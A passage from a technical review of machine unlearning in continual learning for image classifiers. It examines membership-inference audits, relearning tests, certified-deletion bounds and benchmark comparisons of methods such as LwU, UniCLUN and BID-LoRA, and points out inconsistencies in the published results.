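Across deletion methods, networks and types of deletion, U-LiRA's AUC was higher than the average attack's accuracy in 48 of 54 comparisons on CIFAR-10 (median gap 22 points) and 53 of 54 on CIFAR-100 (median gap 20 points). Part of the gap arises because the same attack usually has a higher AUC than accuracy. For two normal distributions with the same spread, for example, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to an AUC of 77%. The rest is probably a real difference between the attacks, because for whole-class deletion on CIFAR-10,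 U-LiRA separated the original model perfectly from a retrained one, while the average attack scored 57%.

### Two results for the same test

Vahedifar and colleagues tested the deletion of individual CIFAR-100 pictures from the small network. A model retrained without these pictures classified 69.5% of them correctly. SalUn came close with 74.8%, but its U-LiRA AUC was 89.5%. LwU classified 95.6% correctly, but its AUC was 55.1%, close to chance. The researchers conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to deletion, and that LwU deletes much better than its accuracy suggests.

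An appendix table, however, gives LwU an AUC of 76.5% for this kind of deletion. Other numbers in the paper also conflict. At a 1% false alarm rate, the attack finds none of LwU's deleted pictures in the main results but 15.8% of them in an appendix plot. For the model before deletion, the two results are close, at 22.2% and 21.8%. According to the appendix, an earlier summary table and the plots used incompatible settings for deleting single examples. The appendix defines a common protocol with 4,500 deleted pictures.

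The higher AUC is more believable. Imagine an attacker who looks only at whether the model classifies a deleted picture correctly. LwU's model does so for 95.6% of them and the retrained model for 69.5%, which gives this crude attack an AUC of

$$\frac{0.956 + (1-0.695)}{2} = 0.63.$$

U-LiRA also uses the model's confidence, so it should not do much worse than 63% on the same pictures, which makes 55.1% hard to explain. The model's AUC was 81.6% before deletion, so a value of 76.5% would mean that LwU removed little of what the network had learned from individual pictures. The general point about accuracy may still hold, because SalUn's high AUC also supports it, but this comparison doesn't show that LwU protects individual pictures well.

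### U-LiRA during a sequence

Vahedifar and colleagues also ran U-LiRA at several stages of their five-task sequence. When they deleted a whole class and used an output mask, the attack's AUC fell from 83.6% before the deletion request to 48.4% after repair, and it stayed near chance while the model learned the later tasks. This is the best evidence that a deletion by LwU can survive further learning.

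U-LiRA reveals little about the features because it uses only the probability of the correct label. If a mask sets that probability to zero in both the unlearned and the retrained model, the attack cannot tell them apart, so even a masked network that had unlearned nothing would pass. To rule this out, an auditor would have to run the test without the mask or add a probe of the features.

U-LiRA also takes a lot of compute. Every shadow model has to go through the whole sequence of learning and deletion, and Vahedifar and colleagues trained 16 of them for each of three runs. An operator with enough compute to do that for every deletion request could retrain the model instead. The test is therefore better suited to checking a method before it is deployed than to checking each deletion afterwards.

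### How quickly does the class come back?

A relearning test trains the model briefly on the deleted class and measures how fast accuracy on that class rises. If the model recovers the class much faster than the retrain reference learns it, something useful must have remained in the model. The table shows a version by Vahedifar and colleagues, in which a ResNet-18 was trained only on the deleted CIFAR-10 class.

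| | After deletion | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0% | 62.0% |
| LwU | 3.7% | 6.5% | 94.0% |
| Bad teacher | 0.1% | 56.4% | 97.8% |
| No deletion | 93.9% | 66.2% | 94.7% |

After one epoch, LwU looks almost as good as retraining. After five, it has recovered as much as a model that never deleted anything. The last row also shows a fault in the test, because extra training on the class lowered the original model's accuracy on it from 94% to 66%. This probably happened because batches with only one class disrupt the layers that normalise features using running averages.

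Another version of the test froze those averages and mixed in an equal number of retained pictures. LwU's accuracy on the deleted class rose from 0% to 95.4% in one epoch, while the retrained model's stayed at 0%. The average membership attack had scored 53% on the same LwU model, close to the 51% for retraining. So a model can have zero accuracy on a class and nearly pass a membership test, yet relearn the class in one epoch.

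Part of the difference may come from the output layer. Retraining pushes the logit of the missing class down on every image, and a short test may not raise it again, however useful the features are. On CIFAR-100, LwU and the retrained model both stayed at 0% after one epoch, but the test may have been too short to show a difference, since a CIFAR-100 class has only a tenth as many training images as a CIFAR-10 class.

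The relearning test can also be too easy. In the sequence of two-class tasks, every model, including the retrained one, relearned the deleted class to between 76% and 99% accuracy within one epoch. Choosing between two classes is so simple that a model can learn to do it without any memory of the deleted class. The test is therefore informative only at a length and difficulty where the original and retrained models clearly differ.

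### Relearning without any pictures

Relearning tests normally use real pictures of the deleted class, and these pictures can teach the model something new. *Source-Free Class Relearning* avoids this by relearning the class without images. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which class was deleted, but has neither training data nor an older copy of the model. The method creates artificial feature vectors, chooses among them using the model's confidence, and retrains only the output layer. It uses real pictures only at the end, to measure accuracy.

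Relearning succeeds if accuracy on the deleted class rises by at least a chosen amount $\delta_f$ while accuracy on the retained classes falls by no more than $\epsilon_r$. Without the second condition, a model that labelled every input "truck" would count as having relearned trucks. The paper combines recovery and retention into a single relearning score instead of fixing the two limits.

The artificial vectors don't have to look like real features of the deleted class. The paper proves that, up to an error term, they push a training step in the right direction if their average points roughly the same way as the average of the real features. The proof covers only the first step and only the vectors' part of the loss, so it explains why relearning is possible but doesn't predict how much the model will relearn.

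The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and two vision transformers. Some deletion methods resisted relearning, but with others, the model regained much of its ability to recognise a class on which it had scored close to zero.

Recovery alone doesn't prove that the model kept a trace of the deleted data. A network trained to recognize buses and cars may have features that also distinguish trucks, even if it was never trained on trucks. The paper therefore runs the same procedure on a model retrained without the class and subtracts that model's relearning score from the unlearned model's. Several methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some scored higher than the retrained model. For the rest, general-purpose features could explain the recovery.

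The test also requires access to the weights, so it matters most when an operator publishes a model or hands it over. Someone who can only submit pictures and read the answers could not retrain the output layer. The operator could, and the next round of ordinary training might also do so. *Source-Free Class Relearning* cites earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who reversed the deletion of individual examples by fine-tuning on retained data alone. Continual learning normally includes training on retained data, so a deleted class could return without an attack.

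## What does theory say about protecting old knowledge and erasing some of it?

An audit measures what one model has kept of its deleted data. Mathematical analysis can establish, before any deletion request arrives, a limit on how far the resulting model may be from the retrain reference. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026) derive such limits for continual learning in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*. They study the simplest kind of protection, a penalty on changing the weights, and requests that delete whole tasks.

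To learn task $t$, the model moves from its previous weights $w_{t-1}$ to

$$w_t = \arg\min_w\ \hat F_t(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where $\hat F_t$ is the average loss on the task's data. This is like Elastic Weight Consolidation with every weight equally stiff. A larger $\lambda$ protects old tasks better but makes new ones harder to learn. The retrain reference is the same procedure run on the remaining tasks in their original order, as in the definition of Liu and colleagues.

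### Certified deletion

Certified deletion relaxes exact deletion by allowing a stated difference between the distributions of the deleted and the retrained model. For every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{deleted}\in O]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained}\in O]+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely one procedure is to produce a given model than the other, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced this definition for removing single examples.

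Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model deleted certain data and that it never had them. If $\delta = 0$, studying the model can raise the probability of a deletion from 50% to at most 52.5% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but to as much as 99.97% when $\varepsilon = 8$. Calling a deletion "certified" therefore tells readers little unless they also know $\varepsilon$.

Moving the weights close to the reference is not enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular example was in the training data. A deletion that leaves this weight at 0.001 still reveals the example. Random noise can hide such traces. If the internal model is within a distance $\gamma$ of the reference, Hu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each weight, with standard deviation

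$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

and publish only the noisy model. A more accurate deletion has a smaller $\gamma$ and needs less noise, so the published model works better.

### Splitting the excess risk

Hu and colleagues judge the published model by its excess risk. This is its expected loss on the retained tasks, minus the lowest loss that any single model could reach on them. They split it in two:

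$$\underbrace{F(\text{published})-F(\text{retrained})}_{\text{deletion}}\ +\ \underbrace{F(\text{retrained})-F(\text{best})}_{\text{continual learning}}.$$

If the best possible loss is 0.5, the retrained model's loss is 0.8 and the published model's loss is 0.9, the excess loss is 0.4. Continual learning accounts for 0.3 of it and deletion for 0.1. Both parts concern only the retained tasks. The certificate covers the deleted tasks, and a poor deletion increases the risk through extra noise.

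For the deletion part, the limit is

$$L\,\gamma\left(\frac{\sqrt{2d\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}+1\right),$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $d$ is the number of trainable weights. The noise term grows with $\sqrt d$ because every weight gets its own noise.

Their limit on the continual-learning part is less useful because it doesn't help in choosing $\lambda$. With more than two tasks and positive curvature, the limit is lowest when $\lambda$ is infinite and the model never learns anything. This happens because the formula's only information about where the weights are is the radius $r$ of the region that contains them all. The starting point is at most $r$ from the best weights for any task, while the best weights for two tasks can be $2r$ apart, so staying at the starting point looks safest. Hu and colleagues also derive a finer version for two tasks of equal curvature.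 In that version, by the triangle inequality, no $\lambda$ gives a lower limit than $\lambda = 0$, which means no protection of old knowledge.

Linear regression allows sharper results. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks that arrive in random order and that one set of weights could solve perfectly. Without a penalty, the best known upper bound on expected loss after $k$ rounds shrinks like $1/k^{1/4}$. The paper proves that a fixed penalty improves this to $(\log k)/k$ if $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $\log k$. A penalty that grows during the sequence gives $1/k$, which no method can beat in the worst case. If the aim is only to retain old knowledge, protection should therefore get stronger as tasks accumulate. The analysis doesn't include deletion.

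### What remains of a deleted task

An operator can respond to a deletion request by only adding noise. Hu and colleagues call this natural forgetting because it relies on later learning to gradually erase the task. Their limit on how much of the task remains has two parts.

Learning a task can move the weights by at most $L/\lambda$, because at the end of training the penalty's gradient, of size $\lambda\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|$, balances the loss gradient, whose size is at most $L$.

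Every later task then changes the gap between the model and the reference, since both learn that task from the same data. If the curvature of the loss is at least $\mu$ in every direction, the gap shrinks at least by the factor

$$\rho=\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

After $k$ further tasks, the residue of the deleted task is therefore at most

$$\frac{L}{\lambda}\,\rho^{\,k},$$

and $\gamma$ is the sum of these residues over all deleted tasks. With $L=\mu=1$, the formula gives:

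| Retained tasks learned since | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=9$ | $\lambda=99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.009 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 9 leaves a smaller residue of a task the model has just learned, because learning it moved the weights less. Five tasks later, the residue is twice as large as with $\lambda=1$, because the stronger penalty also preserves it. For a task learned $k$ steps ago, the residue is largest at $\lambda=k-1$ and shrinks as $\lambda$ rises further. At $\lambda=99$, little remains of any task, since the model hardly learned any.

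Only retained tasks count towards $k$, because the reference model never learns the deleted ones and so they don't bring the two models closer together. Suppose a model with $\lambda=1$ has learned five tasks since the deleted one. If the operator then deletes two of those five, $k$ drops from 5 to 3 and the limit for the first deleted task rises from 0.031 to 0.125. The two newly deleted tasks also add their own residues.

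The penalty applies equally to all old tasks, so whatever makes the model gradually forget a deleted task also makes it forget the tasks it should keep. Increasing the penalty over time, which is best for retention in linear regression, slows this forgetting. If $\lambda$ takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, the limit for the first task is still 0.29 after five more tasks, nine times as high as with $\lambda=1$ throughout.

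### Correcting for the deleted task

Hu and colleagues' more accurate method reverses the step that the deleted task caused. For each task, the operator stores the change in the weights and the curvature of the loss, described by a matrix $H_i$ (the Hessian). To delete task $s$ alone, the method computes

$$w' = w+\Big(\prod_{i>s,\ i\ \text{retained}}\lambda\,(H_i+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big)\,(w_{s-1}-w_s).$$

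The last bracket reverses the original step. The product shrinks this reversal by as much as later learning has already shrunk the task's effect.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, $\lambda=1$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$, where $a$ is the best value for the task. The weight starts at 0, and a task with $a=1$ moves it to 0.5. Two later tasks with $a=0$ move it to 0.25 and then 0.125. If the model had never learned the first task, its weight would still be 0. Deleting that task therefore takes a correction of $-0.5\times0.5\times0.5=-0.125$, which returns the weight to exactly 0.

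The correction is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a neural network the curvature varies, and the operator can measure it only along the path the model took, which included the deleted task. Guo and colleagues use a similar correction, one Newton step, to remove examples from linear classifiers. Like the subtraction in *ACU*, it is exact for squared error. With other losses it leaves an error, and their upper bound on that error grows in proportion to the number of removals. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) argues that one Newton step is not accurate enough when the model has very many weights.

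The stored records allow deletion without any old images, but they take up space. The full Hessian of a network with 420,000 trainable weights has about 176 billion entries. Hu and colleagues therefore approximate it, either by keeping only its diagonal or by building it from the gradients of the network's outputs (the Gauss–Newton approximation).

### Deletion that ignores the training history

A method that uses only the deleted data has no such records. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, using two linear models that learned the same two data sets in opposite orders, with the same kind of penalty as above. The models end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the data to be deleted then enlarges every difference that affects predictions on those data. A difference that grows by 10% per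 step would be about 117 times as large after fifty steps.

Yu and colleagues prove that the two models' predictions diverge exponentially, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to a given retrained model. The proof assumes that both orders are compared with the same retrained model. Hu and colleagues' definition gives each order its own, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. A method that ignores the order would still have to reach a different target for each order, with no information about which one is correct.

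In experiments with language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues also found that data are usually hardest to delete right after the model has learned them. Deletion was slowest at that point in 13 of 15 combinations of model and deletion method. This result fits the residue formula, in which the most recent task leaves the largest trace. However, the experiment measured how fast the probability of the deleted answers fell, while the formula bounds the distance to a reference.

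### Why the order of requests matters

Suppose someone deletes task 12 at step 15 and task 13 at step 17. The first correction shrinks the reversed step by the factors for tasks 13, 14 and 15. After the second deletion, the reference skips task 13 too, so the first correction has one factor too many. The full formula has an extra term that revises earlier corrections, but this term also relies on approximate curvature, so the errors accumulate.

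The additional error vanishes if each request deletes only tasks that the model has learned since the previous deletion. (The finding of Xing and colleagues, that a model should learn before it deletes, concerned the order of the two phases within a request.)

Hu and colleagues compared two schedules that deleted the same 13 of 30 tasks. With the Gauss–Newton approximation, the disorderly schedule ended about twice as far from the reference as the orderly one. But the disorderly schedule also spread the deletions over eight requests, while the orderly one used four, so the schedules differed in more than order. The orderly schedule also breaks its own rule once, deleting tasks 24 and 25 at step 26 even though there was a deletion at step 25. A fairer test would keep the number and timing of the requests the same and change only which tasks each request deletes.

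The theory also suggests a hybrid method that corrects only for tasks learned since the previous deletion and leaves older ones to natural forgetting. After each deletion request, the operator can discard the stored records of all earlier tasks.

### The CIFAR-100 test

The main experiment split CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks and trained only a three-layer classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18 that had been pretrained on other data. The table gives the results for the disorderly schedule. The error is the final distance between the internal model's weights and those of the reference.

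| Method | Final error | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 951 s | 932 MB |
| Correction, Gauss–Newton | 0.0087 | 269 s | 5,679 MB |
| Correction, diagonal | 0.0094 | 284 s | 1,130 MB |
| Hybrid, Gauss–Newton | 0.0463 | 265 s | 2,232 MB |
| Hybrid, diagonal | 0.0451 | 278 s | 1,114 MB |
| Natural forgetting | 0.0835 | 261 s | 974 MB |

Natural forgetting does not change the weights, so its distance of 0.0835 is the baseline. The correction removes about 90% of that distance and adds only 8 to 23 seconds to the whole sequence. The hybrid removes about 45%. It saves a lot of memory with Gauss–Newton, but the plain diagonal correction uses half as much memory as the Gauss–Newton hybrid and is five times as accurate. With the diagonal approximation, the hybrid saves only 16 MB. There is little reason to use the hybrid on this network, although a longer sequence would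 make the stored records larger.

Hu and colleagues then added the noise needed for $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. With the Hessian-based methods, test accuracy stayed close to that of retraining. Natural forgetting did worse when the noise was based on the theoretical limit instead of the measured error. In this test, Gauss–Newton had a limit of 0.0222 and a measured error of 0.0040, while natural forgetting had a limit of 0.0899 and a measured error of 0.0465. These measured errors differ from those in the table above. A different schedule can't explain the difference for natural forgetting, which ignores the order of requests, so something else in the set-up must have changed.

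The excess-risk formula is too loose to be useful for a model this large. With 419,684 trainable weights, the bracket in the deletion part is about 430, so even the smaller limit of 0.0222 allows an extra loss of 11, more than twice the loss of 4.6 from guessing evenly among a hundred classes. The measured accuracy is therefore much better evidence than the formula that the published model still works.

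In another experiment, raising $\lambda$ to strengthen protection reduced the deletion error by limiting what each task could change. It also lowered accuracy when nothing was deleted, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model adapting less to new tasks. The conflict they measured was therefore mainly between deletion and new learning.

### How much the certificate covers

The method removed the influence of batches of pictures, but the test doesn't show that it can remove a class from the model. Each task contained pictures from 80 to 100 of the 100 classes, so the reference model could still learn every class after the deletions. The certificate also didn't cover the frozen network, which exact deletion from an output layer leaves out too.

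The theory assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the penalised loss and that the weights stay in a region where the slope and curvature have known limits. It allows negative curvature, which is common in neural networks, but then no longer guarantees that the residue fades through natural forgetting. Hu and colleagues estimated the lowest curvature at −0.8. That makes $\rho$ larger than 1, so the upper limit on the residue grows with every new task.

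Their estimates also suggest very little natural forgetting. The limit of 0.0899 for 13 deleted tasks implies a $\lambda$ of about 180, while the curvature lay between −0.8 and 5. Each later task would have removed less than 3% of the trace, and at least about two thirds of it would have remained after fifteen tasks. The errors were small because each task had barely moved the weights.

The certificate depends on the accuracy of these estimates. Hu and colleagues estimated the curvature from 100 random points in the region, and the slope $L$ from differences in loss between pairs of such points. The proof needs the steepest slope anywhere in the region, which random pairs can easily miss. If the true $L$ is larger than their estimate of 1.17, the noise may be too weak to guarantee the stated $\varepsilon$.

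Finally, the basic guarantee covers only the published model, not the internal one that the operator keeps training. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) introduced this distinction and calls deletion "perfect" if the guarantee also covers everything the system saves. Natural forgetting never deletes anything from the internal model. The full correction keeps the weight changes caused by deleted tasks because it needs them to revise its corrections after later requests. Neither method would satisfy an erasure request that covers the operator's own files.

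The guarantee also applies to each published model separately. Because the method adds fresh noise at every step, someone who collects many versions could average out some of the noise, especially if the internal model changes slowly.

Hu and colleagues also offer a stronger version that covers the internal model. The operator discards the noise-free weights after each deletion and continues training from the noisy ones. The noise accumulates, and the limit on the error grows by a factor of $1+\xi$ with each deletion request, where $\xi$ is proportional to the number of trainable weights. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and a 1% chance that the limit fails, this factor is about 1.8 million, and noise on that scale would destroy the model.

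## How do the schemes compare on the same sequence of requests?

Results from separate papers can't be used to rank these methods, because the networks, data splits and requests differ. Two teams have each run several joint methods through the same sequence of requests. In April 2026, Rachapudi and colleagues published a test with six requests that each replace ten classes. In November 2026, Vahedifar and colleagues published one that deletes a single class partway through five learning tasks. In each test, the team's own method came first.

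### Six requests that each replace ten classes

The six-step test starts with a vision transformer trained on classes 0 to 29 of CIFAR-100 and applies the sliding ten-class cycles described earlier until the model covers classes 60 to 89. Rachapudi and colleagues repeated the test on images of a hundred people's faces, removing ten people and adding ten at each step. A buffer held 10% of the retained images. They also trained a reference model directly on each set of thirty classes.

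The main score is overall accuracy on the thirty current classes. Twenty of these are retained and ten are new, so it should be

$$\text{overall} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{retained} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{new}.$$

Nearly all the published figures fit this formula, but step 5 on CIFAR-100 does not. There, the overall accuracies of all five rival methods are exact copies of their values from step 3:

| CIFAR-100, step 5 | Retained | New | Overall, published | Overall, recomputed |
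|---|---|---|---|---|
| BID-LoRA | 72.33% | 80.80% | 75.16% | 75.15% |
| UniCLUN | 73.25% | 74.25% | 71.99% | 73.58% |
| UnCLe | 70.98% | 77.82% | 74.42% | 73.26% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 71.35% | 76.36% | 75.81% | 73.02% |
| Mnemonic codes | 68.98% | 78.91% | 73.75% | 72.29% |
| CLPU-DER++ | 69.00% | 75.89% | 74.31% | 71.30% |

UniCLUN's published figure is lower than both of the accuracies it should average, which is impossible for an average. The mistake puts BID-LoRA, the team's own method, at a disadvantage: it comes second at this step in the published figures but leads by 1.6 points in the recomputed ones.

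UnCLe's overall accuracy at step 1 is also half a point too low, because it is a plain average of the retained and new accuracies. On faces at step 5, two pairs of methods have the same retained accuracy to two decimals, which could be a coincidence or another copying error.

The next table uses recomputed figures. The gap is the distance from the reference model in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-100, average of six steps | Gap at step 1 | Gap at step 6 | Faces, average of six steps |
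|---|---|---|---|---|
| BID-LoRA | 75.0% | 2.8 | 5.6 | 92.5% |
| UnCLe | 73.6% | 1.5 | 7.8 | 91.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 72.7% | 3.3 | 9.7 | 90.6% |
| Mnemonic codes | 72.6% | 5.3 | 10.7 | 90.9% |
| CLPU-DER++ | 72.4% | 8.6 | 7.3 | 90.6% |
| UniCLUN | 72.4% | 5.5 | 5.8 | 90.7% |
| Reference model | 78.0% | – | – | 95.7% |

BID-LoRA has the highest average on both data sets, although it trains only about 5% of the network's weights and the others train all of them. It leads UnCLe by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on faces, and the results include no estimate of variation between runs. In the last four CIFAR-100 steps, all of BID-LoRA's retained accuracies are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that each was measured on about 300 predictions. With so few predictions, chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2.6 points. BID-LoRA's lead may be real, but the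 order of the other five methods is weak evidence of which is better.

All the methods performed similarly on deletion. None scored above 2.4% on the deleted classes of CIFAR-100 or above 1.0% on the deleted faces, while guessing among thirty classes gives 3.3%. Rachapudi and colleagues report one such figure per step, combining the newest deletions with earlier ones, so it is unclear whether the figure would show a model starting to recognise earlier deleted classes again.

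### Did the other methods lose accuracy over the six steps?

On CIFAR-100, mnemonic codes lost 5.1 points between the first and last steps, UniCLUN went from 73.37% to 73.33%, and CLPU-DER++ gained 1.5 points. Rachapudi and colleagues write that methods such as mnemonic codes and UniCLUN lost 3 to 8 points, but on this dataset that is true only of mnemonic codes.

Accuracy changes partly because the classes differ at each step. At step 2, for example, UniCLUN's accuracy fell by 3.7 points and the reference model's by 3.3. Comparing each scheme's gap to the reference model allows for this. By this measure, UniCLUN was more stable than BID-LoRA. Its gap stayed between 4.9 and 5.9 points throughout, while BID-LoRA's was between 1.3 and 3.3 points for five steps and then rose to 5.6, only 0.2 points smaller than UniCLUN's at the end.

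The test can't show a slow loss of the model's original knowledge either, because none of the original classes is left after three requests, and no new class has to be retained for more than two further requests. Measuring long-term retention would require keeping some classes for the whole sequence.

It is also unclear how closely the rival methods match their original versions. Rachapudi and colleagues write that mnemonic codes are incompatible with pretrained models, that UnCLe can't be applied to such models directly, and that Huang and colleagues' method doesn't support pretrained vision transformers. They still report results for all three on such networks, without explaining what they changed.

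CLPU-DER++ has a similar problem. It deletes classes exactly by discarding a separate network, but the first classes deleted in this test were trained jointly as part of classes 0 to 29, so they had no separate network to discard. At step 6, it still classified 0.87% of the deleted images correctly, which a discarded network could not do. The version tested therefore probably did not delete exactly.

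### One deletion in the middle of five tasks

Vahedifar and colleagues ran several joint methods on the same five-task CIFAR-100 sequence as the careful pairings described earlier. They used a ResNet-18 and deleted one class from the first task after the third task. Testing was task-incremental.

LwU, the paper's own method, resets the weights that matter only to the deleted data and freezes those that matter only to the retained data. It adjusts weights that matter to both with a small step that raises the loss on the deleted data but, to a first approximation, not on the retained data. It then applies the repair with the masked old teacher.

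The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. Except where noted, LwU and the pairings could use 2,480 retained images from the first three tasks during deletion. UniCLUN had these and a buffer of 1,000 images, while CLPU-DER++ had a buffer of 600 images and a copy of the model.

| Method | Final accuracy | Deleted class: after deletion → at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LwU | 73.65% ± 1.13 | 0% → 0% |
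| LwU without images from tasks 1 and 2 | 72.55% ± 1.51 | 0% → 0% |
| Retraining without the class | 71.75% ± 0.73 | 0% at the end |
| LwF with SalUn | 69.94% ± 2.45 | 4.4% → 2.3% |
| EWC with SCRUB | 66.90% ± 0.89 | 68.9% → 65.5% |
| CLPU-DER++ | 65.81% ± 1.25 | 0% → 0% |
| LwF with SSD | 64.53% ± 9.76 | 30.9% → 32.8% |
| UniCLUN | 49.62% ± 10.16 | 28.1% → 25.7% |

LwU scored higher than the retrain reference, but this doesn't mean that deletion improves a model, because LwU's repair also revisits images from old tasks, which works like a short session of replay. When the repair used no images from the first two tasks, LwU's accuracy was almost the same as in a run with no deletion.

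With EWC and SCRUB combined, accuracy on earlier tasks didn't fall at all after the model had learned them, but the protection was so strong that the model also kept the class it was supposed to delete. CLPU-DER++ deleted the class completely, although it had to know in advance which class would be deleted. With its small buffer, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 16 points by the end.

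LwF with SalUn came closest to LwU. Both use distillation from the previous model while learning new tasks, and distillation seems to matter more for accuracy than LwU's frozen weights. When Vahedifar and colleagues removed distillation from LwU, final accuracy fell to 48.8%. Unfreezing the weights instead gave 74.0%, slightly higher than the full method.

LwU was slower than SalUn and UniCLUN in a separate test that deleted one CIFAR-100 class from a ResNet-18. It took 125 seconds, compared with about 7 seconds for each of the other two and 1,086 seconds for retraining. These times are rough because other jobs were running on the same processor.

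### Timing and the number of retained images

Vahedifar and colleagues also varied when LwU received the request and how many retained images it could use. They ran the same variations on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. Each cell gives final accuracy, then final accuracy on the deleted class. In the standard setting, the request comes after task 3 and LwU can use 10% of the retained images.

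| LwU setting | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.65% / 0% | 95.91% / 6.9% |
| Deletion after task 2 | 73.81% / 0% | 95.82% / 16.9% |
| Deletion after task 4 | 74.12% / 0% | 95.91% / 1.6% |
| Deletions after tasks 2 and 4 | 74.28% / 0% | 96.60% / 15.5% |
| 1% of retained images | 71.80% / 0% | 95.79% / 66.2% |
| 5% of retained images | 73.35% / 0% | 95.88% / 27.7% |
| 25% of retained images | 73.75% / 0% | 95.89% / 0% |

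LwU deleted the class in every setting on CIFAR-100 and matched the retrain reference with as little as 1% of the retained images. On CIFAR-10, it failed to delete the class when it had few retained images. The effect of timing is less certain there, because results varied by up to 24 points between runs.

On CIFAR-10, deletion depends on images of other classes because the repair does most of the deleting. Right after the request, accuracy on the deleted class was 6% with the full method, 96% without the repair, and 95% with an unmasked teacher. Leaving out the reset of weights made little difference, with accuracy at 5%. In the one run with published figures, the share of weights to reset was zero to two decimal places.

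Each step of the repair with a masked teacher lowers the deleted class's logit, and fewer images mean fewer steps. On CIFAR-100, the deleted class's task has nineteen other classes instead of one, so a smaller drop in its logit may be enough to stop the model from predicting it.

### Twenty tasks and three deletions

In a longer test, Vahedifar and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks of five classes and deleted one class after each of tasks 5, 10 and 15. CLPU-DER++ again had 0% accuracy on all three deleted classes. LwU had 0% on the first two and 4.0% on the third, which fell to 3.1% by the end. LwF with SalUn did much worse on deletion, and its deleted-class accuracy rose back to 28%, as described earlier.

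However, Vahedifar and colleagues report that LwU fell behind the replay methods in accuracy. One possible reason is that LwU freezes more weights after each task and has no old images to train on between deletion requests, while the replay methods keep training on examples of the old classes. Retuning for the longer sequence might change the result. Even so, a lead over five tasks doesn't show which method would be best for a model that has to run for years.

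### Why does UniCLUN do well in one test and badly in the other?

UniCLUN and CLPU-DER++ are the only methods in both comparisons. Their average accuracies were equal in the six-step test, but UniCLUN was 16 points behind in the five-task test. The conditions it faced were very different:

| | Six-step test | Five-task test |
|---|---|---|
| UniCLUN's final accuracy | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Final accuracy on deleted classes | 0% | 25.7% |
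| Network | Vision transformer, already trained on thirty classes | ResNet-18, trained from the first task on |
| Buffer while learning | About 50 images per retained class | About 10 images per class by the end |
| Later learning steps a class must survive | At most two | Up to four |

The buffer figure for the six-step test assumes that UniCLUN had the same buffer as BID-LoRA. If it did, UniCLUN had about five times as many old images per class and had to preserve each class for less time. Its developers had already found that small buffers greatly reduce its accuracy on old classes.

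Deletion was not the main cause of UniCLUN's low accuracy in the five-task test. Vahedifar and colleagues also tested it on a CIFAR-100 sequence without deletions, again with task labels. Its accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by an average of 21 points after it had learned them, compared with 6 points for LwU.

Another likely cause of the difference in deletion is that every request in the six-step test includes ten new classes. In its developers' tests, UniCLUN often deleted a class only partly, and the deletion finished when the model next learned something new. Measuring at the end of a step can therefore miss an incomplete deletion.

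In the five-task test, later learning also usually completed the deletion. The final accuracy on the deleted class averaged 25.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 43.2. Three accuracies can have that average and spread only if one is about 76% and the other two are below 2%. UniCLUN deleted the class almost completely in two runs, but in the third the final model still recognised it about as well as a model that had never deleted it.

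The settings may have contributed too. When Vahedifar and colleagues used UniCLUN for a single deletion from a fully trained model, accuracy on the deleted class was still 27% to 31% for CIFAR-100 and about 42% for CIFAR-10. For these tests, they chose settings that kept the model close to retraining on the retained data, which favours gentle deletion.

Other methods also rank differently from one test to another. Adhikari and colleagues found that SCRUB with DER++ deleted whole tasks but ruined the model, whereas SCRUB with EWC kept the model intact in the five-task test but didn't delete the class. SalUn with DER++ left about 44% accuracy on deleted tasks in one of their sequences, but SalUn with LwF left only 2% on the deleted class in the five-task test. Low accuracy is easier to reach when deleting one class out of twenty, because the model can assign that class's examples to the other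 nineteen. When a whole task is deleted, the model must still choose among that task's classes during the test.

In that sequence, CLPU-DER++ reached 69.8% on the retained tasks, compared with 66.8% for UnCLe, Adhikari and colleagues' own method. UnCLe was slightly ahead in the six-step test, so three-point differences are too small to show which of the two is better.

### What happens without task labels?

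Many real systems, such as the face-recognition gate at an office, don't get the task labels that the five-task test provides. Vahedifar and colleagues ran class-incremental tests on CIFAR-100, but only without deletion:

| Method | Final accuracy | Average fall on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
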